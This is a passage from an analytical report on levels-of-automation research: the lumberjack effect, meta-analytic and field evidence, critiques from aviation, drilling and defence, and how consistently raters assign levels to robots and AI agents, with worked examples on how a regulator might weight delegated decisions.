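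A later flight simulation, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than under either kind of automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision, and it bases this only on the performance results, not on ethics or law.

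### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and colleagues expect more automation to help more while it works and to do more harm when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. One of their examples is software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload, but its errors should harm their work more than a less automated version's would.

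A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counts as a higher degree. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree, then separately ranked their results. Results that did not differ significantly received the same rank.

The two rankings were compared using *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two orders agree. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four conditions make six pairs, so five agreements and one disagreement give (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A tau of 1 means that the orders match completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The formula is adjusted for ties, so if the most automated of three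 conditions gave the best performance and the other two tied, tau would be 0.82.

The team then averaged tau across the experiments that had measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Main task, after automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 |
| Secondary task, after automation broke down | 3 | 0 |
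| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows support the lumberjack effect. Of the 16 experiments on routine work, 12 had a positive tau, three had zero and one had a negative tau. In five of nine experiments, performance after breakdowns fell as the degree of automation rose; it hardly changed in three and improved in one. Both averages differ significantly from zero in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

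The evidence on awareness and workload is weaker. Five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, and the average is at the usual threshold of significance. For workload, the printed p-value is 0.056, but the t-value of −1.28 beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11 for 12 experiments. One of the inputs may also be wrong. Endsley and Kaber's experiment is entered with a tau of 0.80, which means workload rose strongly with automation, but their abstract reports lower workload when the computer selected the action. If the tau should be negative, the average would be about −0.38 and the evidence for a reduction in workload would be stronger.

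Even the clear results reveal little about the size of each step, because the method keeps only the order. If people took 20, 21 and 22 seconds to recover at three degrees of automation in one experiment, and 20, 40 and 90 seconds in another, both experiments would get a tau of −1 for performance, provided all the differences were significant. The team used ranks because few of the original articles reported effect sizes, and acknowledged that ranks could not show whether the trade-off was linear. A regulator would need to know whether it was linear to set a weight for the middle of the scale.

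### A boundary between analysis and choice

The meta-analysis also suggested that the trade-off becomes much sharper where software goes from helping people analyse a situation to choosing an action for them. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance, compared with 0.51 overall. For performance after a breakdown it was −0.90, compared with −0.34. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can take over more easily.

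A sharp boundary could justify a regulator in giving low weights to all forms of analysis and high weights to all forms of automated choice, without much concern for the levels within each group. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The team looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, so the figure of −0.90 is better treated as a hypothesis for new experiments than as a measurement.

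In the meta-analysis, each increase in the degree of automation seemed to add some risk after a breakdown, so the results did not support the common advice that a medium degree is best. Its recommendation was to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over.

### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the experiments reveal little about complex workplaces, because only four of the 18 had participants who were not students. They listed the results of those four separately:

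- Military personnel who planned routes for drones, a task outside their expertise, did worse at routine work as automation increased (tau −0.82).
- Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic simulation showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness.
- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six outcomes.
- Airline pilots in a full simulator did better at routine work as automation increased (tau 1).

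Among the experiments with professionals, only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. The evidence for the harmful half of the lumberjack effect therefore came from eight experiments with students and one with professionals, and the professionals did not show the effect. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but four experiments are too few to make that finding reassuring.

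A defender could reply that the professionals did not show the opposite effect either. One null result and three missing measurements are weak evidence that professionals are unaffected, and experts might even lose more if automation takes away the practice that made them experts. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the results should not be applied to complex workplaces without testing them there, though they accept that the results may be valid for simple ones.

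### Nuclear operators and automated procedures

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed their own data from four older studies in nuclear power plant simulators. Two of the studies compared different degrees of procedure automation, in which software helped people work through the written steps for operating a plant.

In the first experiment, people worked more efficiently in routine conditions when the procedures were automated. The degree of automation did not affect how they handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. The participants worked alone rather than in crews and did not have to use the software. One slide describes them as mostly engineers and a later one as licensed operators, so it is unclear how well they represented professionals.

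The second study used licensed operators and four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. Crews ran test procedures on a system that relieves excess pressure, and at some point a valve failed to close. More automation did not slow their response, worsen their performance or change their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, although the overall difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). However, the operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties did follow the lumberjack pattern.

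Jamieson and Skraaning published this second study as a journal article in 2019 and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test of the model. Their most important objection is that the procedure software kept working when the valve failed. The lumberjack effect concerns people who suddenly lose their automation or receive wrong advice from it. Software that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, could well improve their performance.

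They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at that moment. An operator may know from training alone that a valve's state matters, without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated this criticism and pointed out that the measure responded to changes of scenario and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. This evidence shows that the measure detects something real, but operators could still have lost track of the valve's actual state.

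Wickens and colleagues added that there might have been too few crews to detect a difference, and that their opponents had played down the operators' own ratings. They also noted that the 2019 article acknowledged having no measure of routine performance, which is needed to test the trade-off. A year earlier, Jamieson and Skraaning had recorded the study's performance result in their table as a zero for routine performance.

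On balance, the reply shows that the nuclear study did not refute the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains open whether the effect occurs among professionals. The study's practical lesson, which does not depend on the dispute, is that a weight based on one event may not apply to another. For example, a bank's officers might have to cope with a software outage one week and an organised loan fraud the next. If highly automated software left them worse at handling the outage but better at spotting the fraud, the two events would produce weights of opposite sign.

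The other two nuclear studies were less controlled. In one, automation started up a whole plant and brought it to 50% power while operators, who were unfamiliar with such extensive automation, dealt with system failures. A search of 144 cases flagged 17 in which the operators had probably fallen out of the loop. Plant experts reviewed those 17, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

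A team of experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from simulator records. They counted how often automatic devices acted and subtracted how often people replaced them. They then tried the same with durations, and with separate totals for different kinds of device. The totals did not match the experts' classification, and changing the formula could produce almost any ordering of the scenarios. A regulator who calculated levels from a company's system records could face the same difficulty.

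Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts in a complex simulation with three levels of automation taken from real work. They report that the experiment confirmed some earlier laboratory results obtained with simple tasks and inexperienced people.

### What counts as a failure

The dispute about the valve was over what counts as an automation failure. In 2023 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader definition that includes breakdowns between people and automation, mistakes by organisations, and "systemic" failures, in which every component works as specified but the combination does not.

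In one of several responses, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) agrees that complex systems make failures hard to attribute but doubts that progress requires classifying them. She gives the example of hospital monitors that each work properly but together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding. Calling this an automation failure may direct attention to the devices and away from the hospital that combined them. She would allow several labels for one failure, since an operator's unfamiliarity with a system may be due to poor training, a confusing display or both.

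van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe the proposed categories as based on the visible symptoms of design problems and offer a complementary classification. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would widen the subject further, to systems of many people and many machines.

The weight assigned to a level of automation can depend on which failure an experimenter chooses when measuring how well people recover. Suppose a bank's software stops working. Officers who normally check its recommendations could take over within minutes, while officers who have not seen a file for a year might need days. Now suppose the software keeps running but underestimates risk after interest rates rise. Neither group may notice for months. Results from the outage would suggest that the two arrangements differ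 greatly in weight, while results from the slow error would suggest almost no difference.

### A recent test in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the lumberjack effect on a much larger group, again of students, in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They gave 204 people a simulated air traffic control task. For half, software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant judged whether the two would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved such conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts, and participants had to find and resolve the other six.

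The group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software missed. It did not miss significantly more of them, and its workload was not significantly lower. The slower resolution supports one part of the lumberjack effect, but the experiment did not measure situation awareness or performance on the routine conflicts.

The group with less automation also raised more false alarms, intervening when two aircraft would have passed at a safe distance. Some of its speed may therefore have come from a greater readiness to intervene, which has both benefits and drawbacks in air traffic control.

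The difference in speed was moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations. If recovery times followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the more automated group would be slower than one from the other group about 63% of the time. About 85% of the variation in recovery times occurred between failures faced by the same person. Participants were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict after their workload or fatigue had risen. A weight that depended only on the level would not account for these influences.

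Griffiths and colleagues failed to replicate several results from one of their earlier experiments. In the earlier experiment, participants with more automation recovered more slowly after their trust in it increased. In the new one, trust had no effect on recovery in the same condition, and across both groups people were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above its usual level. Because the results changed even in a standardised task with a fixed failure rate, it is unlikely that one experiment could supply a weight for banks or hospitals.

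Results for driving are also inconsistent. In the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) write that some earlier researchers found that partial automation had a bad effect on drivers' workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### AI assistants

Most of this research involved automation built for one task. An AI agent based on a language model can plan and carry out tasks in many areas, so researchers can vary the human role in each step. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use such an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some users could edit the plan, and some could intervene as the agent acted.

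User involvement helped to repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution. But it took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. It also did not help people learn when to trust the agent, perhaps because a wrong plan can look plausible. Human involvement was therefore useful mainly when the agent had made a mistake that the user could recognise. If a regulator measured the human contribution by its effect on results, it would appear large with a poor agent and small or even negative with a good one, although the users had the same powers in both cases.

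People who formally keep the decision may also not really make it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often unintentionally replace the person's own analysis. The person then becomes a passive supervisor and may reflect and learn less. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits early evidence cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

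The older experiments may be a poor guide to generative AI. According to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), researchers established the lumberjack effect only with trained operators in bounded tasks, whereas generative AI automates all four stages at once for untrained people in almost any area. Whether the effect persists, grows or changes in these conditions is unknown. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, complain that most of the operators in the experiments were students with a few hours of practice. The two criticisms are compatible, since such students know more about their task than most chatbot users but much less than a professional controller. The lumberjack effect is therefore best supported for a fairly narrow group of people.

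### From measured losses to weights

None of these experiments establishes a weight for any level. The air traffic control experiment comes closest because it measured recovery in seconds, which can be compared across levels. Suppose that unaided people would have resolved the missed conflicts in 30 seconds, people with highlighting in 36, and people with automatic resolution in about 48. Highlighting would then account for 6 of the 18 seconds lost, giving it a weight of one third if automatic resolution had a weight of 1. But the 30 and the 36 are invented, and the accuracy results can't be used to calculate a weight because the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

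A more basic problem is that losses of skill or awareness measure how well people could take decisions back, which a regulator may want to know, rather than how many decisions they have handed over. If a bank had its officers decide ten practice files by hand each month, they would probably recover better from an outage. A weight based on recovery would then fall, even though the software still made every real decision.

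A better experiment would measure how much the software's output changes the decision. Suppose two groups of officers receive the same test files, but the software recommends "lend" to one group and "refuse" to the other. If the first group approves 65% of the applications and the second 35%, the recommendation moves the approval rate by 30 percentage points. It would move the rate by 100 points if the software decided alone and by zero if the officers never saw the recommendation. The weight for this arrangement is 0.3. This gives the scale a meaningful zero and comparable steps.

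For the loan office with 300 automatic, 500 assisted and 200 hand-decided applications, a weight of 0.3 gives D = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. The test would not measure the software's influence on which documents officers see, and officers who knew they were being tested might read the files more carefully than usual. The result would apply only to those officers, that software and that kind of loan. At a second bank with the same formal arrangement and mix of applications, officers might approve 90% of the applications marked "lend" and 10% of those marked "refuse". Its weight would then be 0.8 and its D 70%.

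## Reports from designers and operators who used the scales

Airlines, oil drillers and the US Defense Department have tried using levels of automation outside the laboratory, and each attempt led to complaints. Some complaints are about problems that would distort a regulator's count of delegated decisions, while others matter only to the engineers who design the systems.

### Airline policies

Airline pilots can switch on several automatic systems. The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director only shows how to steer. The flight management system works out the route, altitudes and speeds.

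The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included manufacturers, airlines, pilots and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), interviewed airlines about their policies for using flight deck automation. Several had begun with explicit levels of automation in a simple, rigid hierarchy. After trying the levels in training and in flight, several airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select the systems independently and in different combinations. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

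Counting the possible combinations of systems shows why the hierarchy failed. If each of the four systems is either on or off, there are 16 combinations. A scale that adds one system at a time has five levels, so it leaves out 11 of them. Of the 120 possible pairs of combinations, 55 cannot be ranked, because each combination includes a system that the other lacks. For example, with only the autopilot on, the computer steers and the pilot controls the power, while with only the autothrottle on, the roles are reversed. These figures are only illustrative, because some of the 16 combinations would be pointless in a real aircraft and each system has several modes.

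Some airlines required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances, but this rule doesn't help pilots choose between two combinations of automation when neither ranks higher. Some policies also required pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off. The working group thought this could be too simple, since in some aircraft it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic control of engine power on.

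The working group did not name or count the airlines, so it is unclear how many kept their levels. The idea also survived in ordinary speech. The group's own list of skills that training could improve includes judging the "level of use" of automation. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of slides on lessons for the industry, describes levels as useful for communicating ideas but hard to put into operation. A later FAA advisory committee, in *ACT ARC's Recommendation 16-10*, took up the working group's finding that airline policies had focused on the automated systems, or on specified levels, when they should have treated automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

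A regulator who only wants to record delegation does not need a levels-of-automation scale. Suppose that on a 120-minute flight the autopilot is on for 108 minutes and the autothrottle for 60. The pilots have delegated steering for 90% of the flight and engine power for 50%. Recording a percentage for each system describes the flight without ranking combinations of systems, though combining the percentages into a single total would still require weights.

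The FAA evaluates aircraft designs function by function before approving them. In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, explains that specialists may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions, including how the maker has automated each one. They do not use automation categories, which would hide details they need. Kaliardos accepts that categories have some value for research and description but advises caution in using them to set safety requirements.

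He illustrates the loss of detail with the SAE driving levels. By his count, even a coarse description of driving has 24 parts, because it separates steering, speed control and responding to events, distinguishes normal driving from fallback, and makes a few other distinctions. If either a person or a machine could perform each part, there would be about 16.8 million ways to divide the work, but SAE has only six levels. A regulator could record any of these divisions with just 24 entries. Collecting the entries takes effort, though less for a few aircraft designs than for every kind of decision in a bank.

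### The drilling workshop

There is much less evidence from oil drilling. In September 2014 the Society of Petroleum Engineers held a workshop on automating drilling systems. Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, presented both Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's. He said that the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea over its previous five or six meetings. He then asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody said yes. When Greg Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

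This account comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who use it to argue against levels, and it does not explain what went wrong when the engineers tried to apply them. Silence about levels at a workshop is also weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and PetroWiki, the society's own reference site, still has a page on them. The account shows at most that a group of engineers with a practical reason to use levels spent several meetings on them and found no use for them in design.

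### The Defense Science Board's advice

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) contains the most detailed rejection of levels by a public body. The Board gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Defense Department, concluded that they were counterproductive, and advised the department to abandon them.

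One reason was that a single level cannot describe a whole vehicle or mission. A mission involves many functions, some simultaneous, and people and computers may divide each one differently. A drone might follow its route unaided while a person interprets its camera images, so the drone is at two levels at once. The division can also change between take-off, patrol and landing.

The task force also objected that the armed services had turned levels into development roadmaps, in which each higher level was the next milestone. It traced most of these roadmaps to popularised versions of Sheridan's early work, which had only supplied a vocabulary for describing how people and machines were working together at a given moment. Engineers who followed a roadmap concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that people needed to work with it. The resulting systems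 were brittle, working in expected conditions but breaking down in others, and the services had to add staff to compensate.

According to the report, planners had expected to support 20 drone patrols, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. The demand alone might have caused much of this, so the figures do not show that levels were to blame. But the example shows that an aircraft's level reveals little about how many people support it.

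The task force also objected that levels encouraged commanders to fear machines acting without limits. The department had asked it to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and this fear was an obstacle. A regulator has no reason to avoid a measure for making people wary of automation.

In place of levels, the Board proposed examining each design from three points of view:

- **Who uses it.** The needs of the person operating one vehicle differ from those of a team leader directing several or a commander planning the mission.
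- **When they use it.** The division of work may change between the start, the main part and the end of a mission.
- **What it trades away.** An algorithm that performs best in the situations its designers modelled may adapt badly to surprises. A system that follows its plan efficiently may fail to notice that the plan no longer fits. Three other trade-offs concern central and distributed control, local and overall views, and short-term and long-term goals.

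This framework has no scores, so it could not replace levels in calculating a total. But its first two points of view would help a regulator decide which decisions to count. At a bank, loan officers, branch managers and head office could each delegate decisions when the bank offers a loan, collects repayments or deals with a default. That makes nine groups of decisions, and a count of loan approvals covers only one of them.

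The advice reached the department's planners. Bornstein (2015) cited the framework in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing to industry, though this doesn't show that the framework improved any designs. The advice also prompted the article *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods. Woods had also been a member of the airline working group, and the Board's report cites his research. The military and airline reports are therefore not entirely independent evidence, although the airlines had changed their policies because of their own experience.

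### The 2018 debate

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on whether human factors researchers should keep using levels. David Kaber, who had helped write one of the best-known taxonomies, opened it with an article on what such frameworks presume. According to EE World Online, he noted several conceptual criticisms, including that designers should not use some levels, and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question. He was also concerned that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results.

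Kaber nevertheless wanted to refine the frameworks. In later slides, he called for levels that come with descriptions of how people respond to them, using driving as his example. For each SAE level, a designer would see the likely effects on drivers' performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. The entry for level 3 might then include how quickly drivers take over, as well as the requirement that they do so.

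Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers should consider dropping levels altogether. They expected finer levels to predict no better than coarse ones, because they thought the concept itself was probably faulty. They quoted Jordan, who suggested in 1963 that when a discipline reaches a dead end despite hard work, the cause is more likely to be faulty concepts than missing facts. They also rejected two of Kaber's reasons for keeping levels, that they are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer. They argued that a model that predicts badly is not handy for designing a nuclear plant, and that the lack of a replacement does not improve its predictions.

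The experimental evidence behind this argument is still disputed, and the argument applies more to predicting how people will perform than to recording who does what.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels describe industrial plants well, because assigning a mixture of safety protections, controllers and scripts to a single level takes a lot of guesswork. Their work on highly automated nuclear plants raised questions that levels do not address, such as whether operators should interact with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all.

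Miller complained that dividing a continuum into discrete levels loses details that designers need. In Kaber's summary, Miller wanted people and machines to share an understanding of the work so that they could negotiate who does what. For example, a loan officer might tell the software to handle renewals this afternoon but to refer any customer whose income has fallen back to the officer. A list of levels would show that the software decided most renewals and the officer decided a few, but not the instruction that produced this division or the officer's power to change it.

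For a regulator, the harm done by dividing the scale into levels depends on how wide the levels are. Suppose the true weights are known and run from 0 to 1. With ten equally wide levels, each weighted at its midpoint, no decision's weight would be off by more than 0.05, and many of the errors would cancel. But if level 6 covered everything from 0.3 (a day to veto the action) to 0.9 (ten seconds), its midpoint of 0.6 could be off by 0.3. These errors might not cancel, because companies that want fast decisions would mostly choose short delays.

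### Mapping interdependence

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and other researchers observe that many methods for making machines cooperate with people use levels of autonomy to judge the machine and to allocate tasks. They propose *coactive design*, which instead centers on interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other during a task.

An interdependence analysis breaks a task into parts and records who can perform each part, how reliably, and who could help. For a loan, it might look like this:

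| Part of the task | Software | Loan officer | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading payslips | Fast, but misreads some scans | Reliable, but slow | The software flags doubtful scans for the officer to check |
| Estimating the risk of default | Good for ordinary applicants | Better at noticing unusual circumstances | The officer sees which facts produced the estimate and can correct them |
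| Paying out the money | Reliable | Cannot do it without the software | The officer can stop a payment |

Suppose two banks both use level 5, where software pays out a loan only if an officer approves. The first bank gives its officers everything in the last column, while the second shows them only a name, an amount and a button. Although the level is the same, officers at the second bank have little chance of catching a misread payslip.

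The analysis does not produce a total and would need repeating for every kind of task, but it could still help a regulator choose where to look. Level 5 probably deserves a higher weight at the second bank, and testing how often the officers reject bad recommendations would show how much higher.

### Replies from people who still use levels

The defenders mostly proposed keeping levels as part of a larger model or analysis. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the degree-of-automation model and argued that changes to it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley still found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more design factors, so she made the level one variable alongside others such as interface design. Burns thought levels might be too slow to develop for fast-changing technology, and combined degrees of automation with a detailed analysis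 of the work people do.

Some of the critics also accepted a role for levels. Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems, but classification is what a regulator would need them for. Lee thought looking at automated vehicles from several perspectives might work better than refining the single question of who does what.

Endsley later chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Its members included Cummings, Lee and Miller, probably the most direct critic of discrete levels. The report still lists the level of automation among the features of human-AI interaction, along with when the AI system has control, how finely people can direct it, and how they and the system divide authority. Researchers who disagreed about using levels to design systems could therefore accept the level as one part of a description.

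### Which complaints would distort a count

Designers and operators had three kinds of complaints about the scales. A scale is ambiguous if two readers assign different levels to the same system, incomplete if the level omits something important, and a poor predictor if people do not behave as the system's level implies.

| Complaint | Kind | Effect on a regulator's count |
|---|---|---|
| Categories have unclear boundaries | Ambiguity | Inspectors may count the same decision differently |
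| A whole vehicle or plant has no single level | Ambiguity | Serious, unless the regulator grades each function separately |
| Independent systems form no single line | Incompleteness | Small if the regulator records each system, but a total needs weights |
| Levels omit veto times and how much people rely on the machine | Incompleteness | Serious, because these change how much people delegate |
| Levels do not identify who is responsible | Incompleteness | None, though a regulator may need a separate record |
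| Levels do not show how to design displays or teamwork | Incompleteness | Little, unless poor displays make human approval meaningless |
| Levels do not predict performance or workload | Poor prediction | None, unless the weights come from those effects |

Ambiguity causes the most direct harm. Kaliardos gives the example of an FAA plan for air taxis that uses three categories. A "human-within-the-loop" always controls the aircraft directly, a "human-on-the-loop" supervises actively and can take full control, and a "human-over-the-loop" monitors passively and acts when the automation calls for it. Kaliardos notes that today's aircraft seem to fit more than one category, because pilots supervise the autopilot and can take over at any time, but also act in response to alerts.

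Suppose an airline flies 400 hours by hand, with a weight of 0, and 600 hours on autopilot. An inspector who classifies the autopilot hours as "on-the-loop", with a weight of 0.5, would calculate that the airline has delegated 30% of its flying. An inspector who classifies them as "over-the-loop", with a weight of 0.9, would calculate 54%. If inspectors chose between the two categories at random for each flight, large airlines with this mix of flying would all score about 42%, and comparisons between airlines would still work. But if each airline had its own inspector, two identical airlines could differ by 24 percentage points, and airlines that classified their own flights would have a reason to pick the category that gives the lower figure. None of these reports includes data on how often readers disagree.

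Poor prediction affects designers most, because they have to choose a level before anyone has used the system. A regulator counts decisions that people and machines have already made, so poor prediction matters to a regulator only if the weights depend on effects such as workload.

Incompleteness is harder to judge because it depends on what is missing. The airline working group gave the example of a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, in its normal mode, also tells them how to avoid a collision. It is meant to back up the pilots' own efforts to avoid other traffic. Flight instructors described simulator sessions in which the system had been left in a warnings-only mode. Crews commonly took no avoiding action, even when the other aircraft was clearly visible. The instructors believed that training had taught the crews to wait for the instruction. These pilots had formally kept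 the decision about when to avoid another aircraft, and a count based on levels would have classed it as theirs.

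## How consistently people assign and understand levels

In the air taxi example, two inspectors classed the same autopilot differently, which changed an airline's figure by 24 percentage points. Researchers can measure how much real raters disagree by having several people grade the same cases independently.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree. But raters who mostly use the same one or two categories will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

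κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, three people (A, B and C) each labelled 156 scenarios "act", "ask", "request" or "refuse". A and B agreed on 63% of them. A used the four labels 73, 62, 9 and 12 times, and B used them 61, 74, 16 and 5 times. If both had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on about 38% of the scenarios. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.41 for A and B, and 0.42 and 0.48 for the other two pairs.

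*DelegationBench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for all three raters. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8. Merging the labels into "act" and "don't act" raised alpha to 0.54, so the raters agreed more about whether the agent should hold back than about why.

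Raters who disagree about individual cases can still produce similar totals. A and C disagreed in 31 scenarios about whether the agent should act, but A alone chose "act" in 14 of them and C alone in 17, so their totals were 47% and 49% of all scenarios. A and B disagreed in 34, where A alone chose "act" in 23 and B alone in 11, so their totals were 47% and 39%. A regulator who needs only a total can therefore accept a fairly low kappa if the errors roughly cancel out, but deciding whether a particular bank has broken a rule requires agreement on that case.

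Detailed rules can help people assign levels consistently. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. AI models sorted 1,535 answers into five levels, from no AI involvement to full automation, using a fixed sequence of tests, such as whether the developer insisted on approving the AI's work. Two researchers independently re-coded the answers of 67 developers and reached a kappa of 0.94.

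That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.41, because Choudhuri and colleagues weighted each disagreement by the square of its distance. Confusing level 2 with level 3 counted a ninth as much as confusing level 2 with level 5. This weighting is reasonable for ordered levels, though it treats the steps between them as equal. The coders also had an easier job than an inspector would, since they interpreted a few sentences rather than working out how a real system behaves. Even so, about 8% of the answers fell between two levels.

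### Surgical robots

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) assigned a level to every surgical robot they found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older robots with new clearances. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records in FDA databases and graded each by its most autonomous capability.

| Level | Who does what | Robots |
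|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon directly controls every movement | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the particular patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4. High-level autonomy | The robot selects the best plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 |
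| 5. Full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval | 0 |

The scale also has a level 0, for devices without a robot, which the review excluded.

One researcher screened the records and identified the robots. The article describes no second rater for the levels, no agreement statistic and no procedure for settling disagreements. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, reports similar problems in many studies, which use the wrong agreement statistics or give too little information to interpret them.

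A second rater could well have rated some robots differently. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which designs a knee or hip operation around the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on operating rooms, describes the same kind of milling as a level 4 action, because the robot removes the bone under supervision rather than the surgeon doing it by hand. But it also calls the milling a "programmed sequence", which sounds more like level 2 in the table. The FDA attributes even less autonomy to surgical robots. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that none of the robots it has cleared is autonomous.

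Grades may also depend on which documents a rater reads. For three of the robots, companies advertised machine learning features that the FDA summaries did not mention.

Percentage agreement would be a poor check on these grades because so many robots are at level 1. Two raters who each used the levels in the proportions shown would agree on 75% of the robots by chance. If they disagreed about five of the 49 robots, percentage agreement would be 90%, but kappa would be only 0.60.

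The review still shows that levels can be useful to a regulator even if they aren't weighted. Clinical testing data existed for all three level 3 robots, three of the four at level 2, and only 13 of the 42 at level 1. An error in one or two grades would not change this pattern much. Calculating the total amount of delegated surgery would also require the number of operations, because the review counts only robot models.

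### AI agents with several levels

Products with several modes are harder to grade. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 AI agents on a scale from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Most agents received a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent was at L2 to L4. HubSpot's business agents were at L1 to L3 while a customer was designing them, but at L5 once they were running. With evenly spaced weights from 0 at L1 to 1 at L5, ChatGPT Agent's weight could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on how people used it.

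A second person reviewed every entry in the index. The team found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. This low rate is almost no evidence of agreement on levels, because most fields recorded other facts, such as prices and release dates. Even if the reviewers had disputed the level of all 30 agents, that would have produced only 30 discrepancies. Reviewing an existing entry is also an easier test than grading the agent from scratch.

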